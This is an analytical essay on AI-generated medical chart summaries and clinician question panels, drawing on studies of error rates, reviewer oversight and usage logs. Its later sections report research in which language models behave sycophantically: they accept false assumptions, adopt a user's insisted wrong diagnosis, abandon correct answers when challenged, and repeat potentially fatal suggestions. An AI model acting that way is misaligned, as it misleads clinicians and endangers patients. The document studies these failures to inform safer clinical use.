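Many of the error rates now cited come from models that hospitals have since replaced. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) assessed GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. They found that 42% of the summaries contained a hallucination, 47% left out clinically relevant information, 10% contained an inaccuracy, and 33% had no errors. Only 10% of the summaries from GPT-3.5, an older model, were free of errors. Most of the errors had little potential for harm, with a mean harm score of 0.57 out of 7.

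The San Diego physicians tested their tool in 2024, when it still ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 words, and one physician complained that this limited a summary to two notes. ChatEHR can work with records of up to 20 million tokens.

The older studies are more useful for comparing how often omissions and hallucinations occur. The San Diego physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. Part of that gap may be due to hallucinations they missed, because a physician has to check a statement to discover that it is false. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) used a more systematic method. An LLM wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two clinicians compared every sentence of each note with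 the transcript, and looked for relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out.

They found 191 hallucinated sentences (1.47% of sentences in the notes) and 1,712 omitted ones (3.45% of sentences in the transcripts). They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions, but omissions were so much more common that there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

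The number of errors also depended heavily on the instructions given to the LLM. One revision cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Another, which had the LLM extract a list of facts before writing the note, raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. Two hospitals using the same model with different instructions could therefore have very different error rates.

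Larger context windows should prevent some omissions, but not all. The LLM left out the transplant tests even though they were in a note it could read. In a more recent Stanford pilot, physicians used AI-generated text in the final summary for 57% of 384 discharges, and epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) still names missing details as the main concern.

Doctors' own summaries have many errors too. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of 645 discharge summaries by GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, with 649 by clinicians. Practising physicians checked both sets against the full records and scored how much harm could result from missing or incorrect information. They gave a score of 3 or higher to 26.2% of the AI summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the follow-up plans,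 the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

This is a strong argument against expecting AI summaries to be perfect, but it does not fully apply to chart summaries. A discharge summary covers a single stay, which lasted a median of three days in the London study, while a chart summary may have to condense years of notes from several hospitals. The London comparison was also about the quality of the text, and a summary with fewer errors can still be risky if its readers stop looking for them.

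### What reviewers let through

The most direct evidence on how clinicians review AI summaries comes from a randomised trial with real patients in a paediatric emergency department, reported in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). Physicians used standard templates to prepare discharge documents for 59 children. For another 58, they started from an LLM's draft, which they could edit before signing. The researchers then compared the drafts, which contained the LLM's own errors, with the final versions.

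The physicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the LLM had expanded wrongly (27%). The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The likely explanation is that a physician who has just examined a child will notice a symptom the child never had, but may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it replaces something that belongs there. In a chart, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate, and any of the three may look reasonable in a list. If this explanation is right, clinicians reading a chart summary may catch a smaller share of hallucinations than the 82% caught in the trial, because they usually did not witness the events the summary describes.

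Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records as seriously consequential. The trial also shows that the amount of editing is a poor measure of how well physicians check drafts. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 20 of the 44 errors of these two kinds uncorrected.

A study of 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York offers similar evidence. It compared physicians' hospital course summaries, which recount what happened during a stay, with those from an AI tool in Epic. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited the AI summaries less than the physicians' summaries, but the attending physicians who supervise them flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

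The residents thus made fewer changes to the text that had more inaccuracies. Automation bias would explain this, and the study raised that concern. But residents could also have corrected every error in the AI drafts and still edited them less, because a polished AI draft may need only one number changed, while clumsy human prose may need a lot of rewriting even when it is accurate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow individual errors from the draft to the signed note, as the paediatric trial did.

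Biro and colleagues (2025) did this for messages to patients, using errors they knew about in advance. In their simulation, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies and edited them as they saw fit. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they indicated diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

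At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited, so for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the message but left the mistake in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The simulation had no group writing replies from scratch, so some of these mistakes may reflect gaps in the physicians' knowledge. A physician who had not kept up with vaccination guidance could have given the same outdated advice unaided. Only five of the 20 flagged the problem in the case of the child with ketoacidosis, where a knowledge gap is a less convincing explanation because primary care physicians learn to recognise the condition.

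The physicians could catch all four errors from medical knowledge and the patient's message, an advantage that someone reading a chart summary may not have. Medical knowledge will not reveal that a patient's potassium was 3.5 when the summary says 5.0. But physicians may read a summary more critically when they are about to act on it than they read one of 18 messages in an exercise.

More careful reviewing would also use up some of the time that the AI saves, so clinicians who adopted the tool to save time have a reason to skim. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a large patient portal study, presented in July 2026, which found that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave physicians with more editing.

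### Why omissions are the hard case for a panel

There is less evidence on how well reviewers spot omissions. In a South Korean study summarised by the urgent care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 patient cases with and without an LLM. On a scale from 1 to 5, the notes they wrote without the LLM scored 4.03 for completeness, the LLM's unedited drafts scored 4.34, and the drafts the physicians edited scored 4.23. The drop after editing is small, and the physicians may have had good reasons for cutting some details, but on balance their edits did not make the drafts more complete.

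Kahl and colleagues say that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. A doctor has to suspect that something is missing before she can ask the panel about it. If a summary doesn't mention bleeding, she may assume the patient has no history of it.

Sometimes the decision prompts the question. A doctor about to prescribe ibuprofen may remember that it can cause stomach bleeds and ask the panel whether the patient has had one. The summary can also contain a clue. If the 74-year-old woman's summary mentioned a drug to reduce stomach acid, started in May with no reason given, an attentive doctor might ask why and learn about the bleed. Without such a clue, the doctor has to rely on a habit of asking.

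A doctor could quickly use the panel to ask the same few questions about every patient, such as whether they have had a serious bleed, whether anyone has stopped a medicine this year and whether they have any drug allergies. This would catch many predictable omissions. It would help less with the patient having tests for a kidney transplant, because few doctors in an emergency department would think to ask about that.

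She could instead ask an open question, such as what important history the summary left out. The panel then has to pick out what is important, which is where the summary went wrong. It may do better the second time, particularly if the question mentions the decision she faces. "Is there anything in the patient's history that makes ibuprofen risky?" makes a stomach bleed relevant in a way that a general request for a summary does not.

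A panel that can search the whole chart might find a good deal in the 94% of notes that the Mount Sinai summaries did not use. For omissions, this is the strongest point in favour of the checking hypothesis. But the panel searches those notes only when somebody asks a question, and a busy doctor has little reason to ask if the summary seems complete.

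## How often clinicians use question panels and what they ask

A question panel can correct a summary only if someone asks it a question. Stanford, Duke and a university hospital in Brussels have published logs of how often clinicians ask questions and what they type. The logs are good evidence of how popular the panels are, but they reveal much less about whether clinicians use them to check summaries, which nobody set up the logs to measure.

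### How many clinicians use them

Within about three months of ChatEHR's launch, 1,075 of Stanford's roughly 7,000 eligible clinicians had completed its training video. Shah and colleagues report about 100 users a day, each making around three queries. They also report 23,000 sessions, but this appears to be the number of queries, since the logs for the same months contain 16,427 conversations with 23,633 answers.

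About 729 clinicians kept using ChatEHR after their first week. Together they asked about some 1,500 patients a week, or about two per clinician, or four if only half of them were active at a time. Clinicians may save the panel for their hardest charts, where it should help most, but even regular users did not open it for the great majority of their patients.

Duke logged 80,465 tasks from 2,635 Scout users between September 2025 and August 2026, counting any request a clinician typed about one patient as a task. Yeh and colleagues report that most of these users (1,768) started in the 29 days after Duke opened Scout to all eligible staff in July. Among earlier users, 59.8% came back in the month after they first tried it, and 45.9% of those the team could follow for long enough were using it in the sixth month. These earlier users had joined through a research project, often after hearing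 about Scout from colleagues, so the July group may be less likely to keep using it.

The top fifth of Scout users, ranked by tasks per day of use, ran 59.0% of all tasks. They ran a median of five tasks a day, compared with two for everyone else. But 64 of these 527 users had used Scout on only one day, so some of them were probably just trying it out.

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, built an assistant that runs inside Epic on the hospital's own server. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that 1,028 physicians, nurses and students started 14,910 conversations with it between May and October 2025. Just over half used it at least once a week. Penn Medicine reports a little over 1,000 outputs from Chart Hero in the first three months, about 20 per test user.

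### What they ask for

The three hospitals sorted requests into different categories, so the shares below are only roughly comparable.

| | ChatEHR | Scout | Brussels assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the logs | 23,633 | 80,465 | 20,225 |
| Summaries | 30.3% | 40.4% | 26.5% |
| Finding specific information | 27.6% | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| Drafting notes or other text | not listed | 15.7% | 20.7% |
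| Judgements, scores or decision support | not listed | 14.7% | 11.0% |

Shah and colleagues also used software to classify ChatEHR's queries by their wording, which labelled 42.3% as question answering and 30.6% as summarisation. The 42.3% figure overstates how often clinicians ask about a particular fact, because it includes summary requests phrased as questions, such as "What is this patient's medical history?" The labels are also approximate. Clinicians who reviewed 100 queries agreed with the software's labels only about 70% of the time.

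A doctor who doubts a line in a summary would usually ask for a specific fact, such as whether the patient still takes apixaban. Requests for specific facts make up about one in six tasks in Scout's logs, and most of these are probably ordinary lookups, such as the date of the last scan. Checking doubtful statements is therefore probably a small part of what clinicians do with Scout.

The amount of repeated wording suggests the same thing. In 45.5% of Scout tasks, the clinician used either a saved prompt or text already used for another patient. Someone with a doubt about one patient's medicines would normally have to type something new. But a saved prompt is also a convenient way to ask the same few safety questions about every chart. Duke's staff had saved 752 prompts, but the published categories do not separate out safety prompts.

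The people who use ChatEHR most may have no summary to check. Diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases are its busiest departments, followed by nuclear medicine. Colleagues often ask these specialists to read a scan or give an opinion on an infection for a patient they have never met. The panel may be the first thing they consult about the patient. If so, its answer replaces a search through the chart.

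Use also differed by role. Attending physicians used Scout mainly for summaries (50.6% of their tasks). Residents and fellows asked it to extract data into forms or tables more than other groups, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the most drafting. Registered nurses asked for an evaluation in 43.4% of their tasks, but the data covered only 148 nurses, all from the trial and the early rollout, who may not be typical of nurses at Duke.

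In Yeh and colleagues' classification, an evaluation can be a calculation, a cancer stage, a risk assessment or even a recommendation. Requests for evaluations go beyond the information in the record. They are closer than simple lookups to the alerts and suggested categories in the older experiments on automation bias, so the results of those experiments should apply to them more directly.

Geriatricians in Brussels, for example, used the assistant to help with HEMORR2HAGES, a score that estimates how likely a patient on blood thinners is to bleed. The assistant found the raw data correctly but misread parts of the score, including the rule on which bleeding counts. One physician said the conclusion was right but the details were not, and then went through the score letter by letter. That physician knew the score well, but someone who had asked because they did not remember it would have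 had a harder time noticing the errors.

Asking for judgement can also help. Another physician asked the Brussels assistant to explain a patient's falling oxygen level, and it listed tuberculosis among the possibilities, which the team had not considered. During the one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians asked for possible diagnoses in a quarter of conversations. After the assistant opened to the whole hospital, decision support made up 11.0% of conversations. The two categories may not cover quite the same requests, and the pilot physicians were volunteers keen to see what the assistant could do.

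### Most conversations end after one answer

About 75% of ChatEHR sessions had a single question and answer. The remaining quarter must have averaged just under three answers each. Shah and colleagues conclude that clinicians use ChatEHR mainly to retrieve and summarise information, and less to reason through a problem.

The Brussels conversations were about as short, averaging 1.4 user messages. Only 5,315 messages came after the first in a conversation, so at least 64% of conversations must have ended after one message. Conversations in the pilot were longer, with about 1.7 answers each, so users seem to have asked fewer follow-up questions once the assistant was part of ordinary work.

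These totals also give a rough idea of how often clinicians question an answer. About 70% of answers in ChatEHR's logs were the last in their conversation, compared with about 74% in Brussels. If summaries are typical of answers in general, clinicians asked nothing more in the panel after about seven in ten summaries. Many of the follow-ups were probably requests to shorten the text or turn it into a letter.

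Duke's study of Scout doesn't show how often clinicians asked follow-up questions, because the version it studied treated every task as separate. The 80,465 tasks covered 37,002 patient records, an average of about two per record, but a second task could have come from a different doctor months later. Duke could estimate this better by counting how often the same person ran two tasks on the same patient within a few minutes.

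Waiting may discourage some follow-up questions. ChatEHR returned more than half of its answers in under 20 seconds, though answers from large records could take up to 50. Scout's median was 39.9 seconds, and one answer in ten took more than two and a half minutes. Asking a question is usually quicker than searching the chart, but a doctor who has waited 40 seconds for a summary may not want to wait another 40 to check one line of it. If she knows which note she needs, opening it may be faster than asking.

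### Optional AI text often goes unread

Clinicians often ignore AI text even when it is already available. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial of Epic's outpatient chart summaries, though the trial did not test a question panel. Its registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool to Reduce Ambulatory Provider Cognitive*, describes a 90-day comparison of 284 outpatient clinicians who either received the tool or worked as usual. The main outcome was how demanding they found their work.

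Clinicians interacted with 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the software generated, according to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), which reports results from Chin and colleagues. That share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. Over the same period, the share of clinicians who used the tool at least once in a month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%.

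Yesil Science attributes the decline to distrust, since 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. Distrust may be part of the reason, but outpatient doctors also see many of the same patients repeatedly and do not need summaries of histories they already know. If the clinicians learned to open summaries mainly for patients they did not know, 10.5% could be a sensible rate. A breakdown by new and returning patients would help separate the two explanations.

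The tool saved an average of 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, or about eight seconds per use if all the savings came from the 14.2% of cases in which clinicians used the summary. This is some evidence that clinicians weren't generally reading the summary instead of the chart, which should have saved much more time. A few could still have done so without changing the average much.

Clinicians with the tool rated their workload 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale and had slightly lower burnout scores, even though they mostly ignored the tool and it saved them almost no time. They may have been relieved just to have a summary available for the worst charts. They also knew which group they were in, so part of the improvement may have come from their expectations.

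A health system in Hartford had a similar experience, according to a physician's notes on its presentation at Epic's August 2026 meeting (Lin 2026, *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*). Outpatient use of chart summaries dropped quickly, and Hartford shelved the outpatient version, but hospital staff were delighted with a version that drafted the account of a patient's stay. The outpatient clinicians complained more about missing or irrelevant material than about false statements. In one case, the tool had no access to the imaging report that described a lung mass in a patient who was losing weight, and the clinician found the summary misleading.

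That clinician caught a serious omission, and the notes contain no mention of a question panel. A panel with access to imaging reports might have helped someone who had not seen the scan, if they had asked what could explain the weight loss. Using a panel also takes more effort than reading a summary, because the doctor has to open it, think of a question, type it and wait. If outpatient clinicians interact with only one ready-made summary in seven, we should not expect them to ask a panel about most of their patients.

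### What the logs leave out

Clinicians can ask a panel the same question for different reasons and use the answer differently, but the panel's log records each case as a single-turn request for information. Suppose three emergency doctors each ask whether the 74-year-old woman with the head injury is on a blood thinner, and the panel answers that she takes apixaban. The first doctor opens the June clinic note, wonders how old its medication list is, and searches until she finds the cardiologist's letter from May. The second has already read the letter and wants to see whether the panel's answer matches it. The third accepts the answer and orders a drug to reverse the apixaban.

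A doctor can check a summary carefully without typing a second question, so a low rate of follow-up questions doesn't necessarily mean careless checking. A high rate is ambiguous too, because a doctor could ask five questions, get answers that all rely on the same outdated list, and never open the chart.

The method used in the Brussels pilot leaves out even more. To protect patients' privacy, the software sorted conversations using only the first message and an automatically generated title. Doctors challenge answers in later messages, so the published categories don't capture those challenges, which are the part of the conversation that matters most here.

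Shah and colleagues expect that users may check less as they get used to AI-generated text, and recommend that hospitals track whether and how often users view source documents. Yeh and colleagues' usage measures cover tasks, response times and costs, but not how often users opened a citation. Hospital record systems usually log which documents each person opens, so a hospital could combine these logs with the panel's. But opening a document does not prove that the check succeeded, as the prescribing experiment showed.

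Stanford estimates that ChatEHR saves about $2.2 million a year, assuming that each query spares a clinician ten minutes of searching the chart. With 100 daily users making three queries each, that comes to 50 hours a day. Nobody measured how long users spent in the record after a query. If the assumption is right, most queries replace reading that clinicians would otherwise have done. Any of that time they spent checking the answers would reduce the saving but make the panel safer.

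Clinicians rarely rate the answers, so ratings are a limited guide to how often they notice errors. In the Brussels pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 of them positively. In routine use, the hospital collected 190 ratings in five months, for less than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues think the pilot rate was higher partly because the participants were volunteers who knew the team was watching.

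Of the 190, 100 were negative, or about one for every 200 answers. The assistant may have made few errors, or users may have missed most of them or been too busy to report the ones they noticed. ChatEHR's summaries average more than two unsupported claims each, so if the Brussels assistant is at all similar, many errors went unreported. At Stanford, only about 5% of users give feedback. Those who do rated 67.3% of summaries and 77.3% of answers to questions positively.

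The ratings are also noisy. One physician in the Brussels pilot gave a thumbs up to an answer, then commented that it had misreported an eye operation. Another marked a statement about palliative care as a hallucination because the notes did not mention it, but added that it was true. Still, the comments show that some users catch errors. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating in the pilot. One comment, probably written by someone who knew the patient, reads "She received cisplatin", a chemotherapy drug.

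### From a wrong summary to a caught error

For a panel to correct a wrong statement in a summary, the doctor has to open it and ask about that statement, the answer has to expose the error, and she has to act on what she learns. No hospital has measured all of these steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors open the panel for 25% of the patients whose summary contains an error, and that 30% of those who open it ask about the faulty statement. The answer reveals the error in 90% of those cases, and the doctor acts on it in 90% of the cases where it does:

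0.25 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06

In 1,000 such patients, doctors would open the panel for 250 and ask about the error for 75. The answer would reveal the error for about 68, and doctors would act on it for about 61. So the panel would lead them to catch about 6% of the errors, even though it answers correctly nine times out of ten.

A panel that exposed the error every time would raise the total only from 6.1% to 6.8%, while doubling either of the first two numbers would double the total to about 12%. In practice, the question doctors ask probably matters most, since opening the panel more often will not help if they use it to request another summary. In theory, getting them to open the panel offers slightly more room for improvement, because 25% is the lowest of the four numbers.

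The 30% is also probably too high. In the Mount Sinai evaluation of Epic's inpatient tool, the average summary had about 60 statements, so a doctor who picked one at random would land on a particular wrong statement less than 2% of the time. To reach 30%, she would have to pick the wrong statement 18 times as often as she would by chance. That is possible only if the error looks odd, and an omission leaves no statement to pick. If only 5% of doctors who opened the panel asked about the faulty statement, the panel would help them catch about 1% of errors.

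The calculation can underestimate how many errors the panel helps doctors catch, because it treats opening the panel and asking about the error as separate steps. A doctor may open the panel because she doubts a line, and she will then almost certainly ask about that line. If doctors doubted one wrong statement in ten and took every doubt to the panel, they would catch about 8% of errors. They could catch only the errors they doubted, and a panel that waits for questions does little to make them doubt more wrong statements.

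The 90% figure for a revealing answer may also be too high, partly because the panel doesn't always search the whole record. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out Scout's option to search a patient's entire history, which had accounted for 31.7% of tasks in May. Those tasks had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for tasks that covered 30 days. The replacement option covers two years, though users can still enter earlier dates by hand. A doctor who asks about drug reactions with the two-year setting will not learn about one from 2019 unless a more recent document mentions it.

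Catching 6% of errors with the panel would still be worthwhile if doctors kept reading the record as before. But suppose they would otherwise catch 30% of errors by reading the record. If they caught only about 25% of the remaining errors that way when using the panel, the whole gain would disappear. None of the published logs would show such a drop, because they don't cover what doctors read outside the panel.

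## How the question and the shared model shape the answer

Clinicians usually ask a panel one question and stop, so its wording matters a lot. In the invented case of the 74-year-old woman, a doctor about to prescribe ibuprofen might type "Confirm that she has no history of bleeding" or "List every mention of bleeding, with dates." The first request contains the answer the doctor hopes for, while the second favours no answer and gives the doctor entries to look up.

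If the model that answers questions in the panel also wrote the summary, it may repeat the summary's mistakes when it rereads the same notes.

### Leading questions

An LLM is sycophantic when it shifts its answer towards a user's stated belief at the expense of accuracy. A question can also presuppose a false belief without stating it. For example, a clinician might ask "What dose of apixaban is she on?" about a patient who has stopped taking it.

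*Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested LLMs on cancer patients' questions that contained false assumptions, and no leading model corrected more than 30% of them. Newer models seem better at noticing false assumptions. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions that patients had posted on Reddit, where a clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 78%.

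However, GPT-5 still went along with the assumption in 73% of cases, and Opus 4.5 in 60%. When a woman with diabetes asked how to get a splinter out of her red toe, GPT-5 warned her not to try it herself if the toe was red, then explained how to do it. Physicians also reviewed ten GPT-5 answers that did address the false assumption, and in three of them the correction made up 5% or less of the text. A doctor skimming a panel's answer could easily miss a correction that short.

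Current models still fairly often accept a wrong diagnosis when a user insists on it. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,391 written cases and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses for each. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% of the time when it was a plausible alternative to the right one.

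Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, adopting the plausible alternatives in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Sonnet 5 never agreed and Luna agreed in 2.8% of conversations. So even the better models resist plausible suggestions less well than absurd ones. Errors in a chart summary are mostly plausible, like apixaban for a 74-year-old with atrial fibrillation.

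Clinicians' questions may be less safe than the patients' questions used in these tests. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials in which a user put a false medical claim to one of five open-weight LLMs, which a hospital can download and run itself. When the user challenged a correct answer, the odds that the model gave in were 2.62 times as high for someone claiming to be a physician as for a layperson, and 1.23 times as high for someone claiming to be a nurse. Deferring to physicians is often sensible, since they are more likely to be right, but it makes the LLM a weaker check on them.

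### Leading questions when the evidence is available

A question panel has an advantage over the models in most of these tests because it can read the patient's record. Ping and colleagues imitated this in half of their trials by putting the verified answer in the model's instructions. When the false claim was part of the first question, this cut the rate at which the models accepted it from 3.73% to 1.34%. When the user made the claim as a challenge to an earlier answer, the rate fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%. The models still abandoned a correct answer in about one in 16 challenges, even though their instructions contained it. A panel's task is harder because the cardiologist's letter would sit among hundreds of other notes, some of which contradict it.

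*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found a similar pattern with health questions and retrieved documents. Models gave the correct answer most often when the question already assumed it, less often when the question was neutral, and least often when the question assumed the opposite. The false assumption often influenced answers more than helpful documents did. When Sambara and colleagues added medical reference text, GPT-5 addressed false assumptions less often (75% of cases, down from 88%) but also went along with them slightly less often (67%, down from 73%).

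None of these experiments used questions about a patient's chart. Chart questions are often simpler than diagnosis, and a letter saying that the cardiologist stopped a drug leaves little room for disagreement. We therefore expect less sycophancy when the panel has found the right document. The risk is higher when a doctor asks the panel to confirm "no history of bleeding", because the panel has to infer this from the lack of any mention, and the doctor's wording suggests the same answer.

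### "Are you sure?"

Challenging a model's answer is a poor way for a doctor to test it. In Ping and colleagues' trials, models accepted 6.99% of false claims presented as a challenge, compared with 2.53% of those in a first question. A challenge can change the answer even if it has no medical content. In Manoranjan and colleagues' study, a simulated patient who voiced mild doubt without naming a diagnosis changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most of the simulated patients who argued for one.

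If the panel changes its answer after the doctor asks "Are you sure?", the doctor doesn't know whether the change corrects a mistake or is only a response to being questioned. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish correct challenges from incorrect ones. The study tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Simulated clinicians argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

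GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, switched to the clinician's diagnosis in 100% of the first group and 97.0% of the second, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 in reasoning mode switched in about 27% of the first group and 6% to 7% of the second. A reversal by GPT-5 is therefore decent evidence that the clinician was right, but the model also kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong diagnoses after the clinician gave a correct argument.

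A specific question should work better than a general challenge. The question "What do the notes after 1 May say about apixaban?" doesn't push the panel to change its answer, and it directs the panel to the months when the cardiologist's letter would appear.

### Different wordings of the same question

Answers can also change with the wording of a question even when the wording isn't meant to lead. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, a 2026 paper on the stability of clinical LLMs, cites earlier research in which phrasing alone shifted performance by 8% to 50%. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models for medical images changed their predictions across four equivalent prompts, and that the weaker models became even less stable when the input also included long histories.

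Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight LLMs the same clinical trial abstracts and asked paired questions, such as whether a treatment was safe or dangerous for a condition. The two answers reached the same conclusion about the evidence 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive version twice. The wording had a real but small effect on top of considerable random variation. Trial results are often inconclusive, so answers about a patient's chart should be more consistent.

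A Finnish study suggests that the wording of a question can change an LLM's answer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who were having breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. Each model received the whole record and answered every question in two equivalent wordings. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was 95.3% accurate with the first wording and 94.2% with the second. Its two answers had the same meaning 97.3% of the time. In 0.96% of all responses, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error.

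For plain factual questions, the exact wording matters little as long as it isn't leading. But these records were short by hospital standards, at no more than about 27,000 tokens, and the researchers had prepared the questions, which a hurried doctor would word more vaguely.

### When the summary and the panel share an error

A model can be highly consistent and still be wrong. This matters for the panel because doctors may treat its agreement with the summary as a second opinion.

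An invented example shows how much that agreement is worth. Suppose a statement in a summary has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the panel confirms true statements 98% of the time. Among 1,000 statements, 950 are true and the panel confirms 931 of them. What happens to the 50 wrong ones depends on how often the panel repeats the summary's error:

| | Panel repeats 10% of errors | Panel repeats 80% of errors |
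|---|---|---|
| True statements confirmed | 931 | 931 |
| Wrong statements confirmed | 5 | 40 |
| Chance that a confirmed statement is wrong | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Chance that an unconfirmed statement is wrong | 70% | 34% |

If *r* is the share of errors that the panel repeats, the chance that a confirmed statement is wrong is:

0.05*r* / (0.05*r* + 0.95 × 0.98)

If the panel rarely repeats the summary's errors, its confirmation lowers the chance that a statement is wrong from 5% to about 0.5%. If it repeats 80% of them, that chance falls only to about 4.1%, so the doctor learns very little. At 98%, the panel would confirm wrong statements as often as true ones, and the doctor would learn nothing by asking.

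Doctors tend to ask about statements that already look odd, so the panel's mistakes matter more. If a doubtful line has a 30% chance of being wrong, confirmation by a panel that repeats 10% of the summary's errors lowers that chance to about 4%. If the panel repeats 80% of them, the chance is still about 26% after confirmation, though the doctor may feel that she has settled the question.

The Finnish results give a rough estimate of how often a model repeats an error. Llama-3.1-70B got 4.7% of the questions wrong in the first wording and 5.8% wrong in the second, but the meaning of its answers differed for only 2.7% of questions. At least 3.1% of the questions therefore got the same wrong answer twice. That is about two-thirds of the errors in the first wording, so rephrasing could have exposed at most a third of them. If a panel repeated two-thirds of the summary's errors, its confirmation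 would reduce the doubt in the invented example from 5% to 3.5%.

A real panel could do better or worse than that. Answering a question is a different task from writing a summary, so a model that gets a date wrong while condensing 200 notes may get it right when someone asks about it directly. Epic's summaries also often changed in meaning when the tool regenerated them, so some errors, especially omissions, probably appear in one version but not another. However, the two Finnish wordings were neutral, whereas a doctor who has read the summary may include its mistake in her question, which would make the panel more likely to repeat it.

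The source of the error also matters. If the summary's model misread a potassium level of 3.5 as 5.0, a second model reading the same laboratory report will probably get it right. In the apixaban case, however, the model read the June note correctly, but the note itself was out of date. Any model that saw only that note would confirm the prescription. A fresh answer helps there only if it draws on the letter from May.

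### Do the clinician's errors and the chatbot's add up?

*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out. It disputes a common defense of AI assistance, which is that the doctor and the machine will catch each other's mistakes.

A doctor and a question panel can correct each other only when they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor has the wrong idea about 20 of 200 patients. If the panel would make the same mistake in 5% of those cases regardless of what she thinks, both will be wrong about one patient. If it adopts her mistaken idea 30% of the time because her question contains it, both will be wrong about six.

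There is good evidence that LLMs pick up their users' mistakes. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six older models on patients who arrived with a wrong self-diagnosis. Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the models' wrong diagnoses matched the patient's, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

Lopez and colleagues found the same with clinicians' reasoning. They gave each model a case and a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and told it to do its own analysis. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The models also repeated harmful suggestions. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting repeated 25.9% of the next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal. The researchers point out that such content can be hard to spot because the model presents it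 as part of its own analysis.

Good reasoning had a larger effect in the other direction. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often. If clinicians are usually right, sharing their reasoning could improve the model's output overall. But some of that gain comes from the model copying the list, and a doctor who already listed the correct diagnosis gains nothing from reading it again. For someone using the panel to check her own thinking, the 5.4-point loss matters more.

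The clinician reviewing the answer can also make mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that having a clinician as the final filter assumes that people review AI text effectively and consistently. So a doctor could form an early idea, ask a question that assumes it, get an answer that agrees, and then judge the answer by how well it fits the idea.

### Whether conversation itself increases reliance

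Unlike a static summary, a question panel can respond to a doctor's objection. This might make her rely on the panel more, even if the facts it offers are no better.

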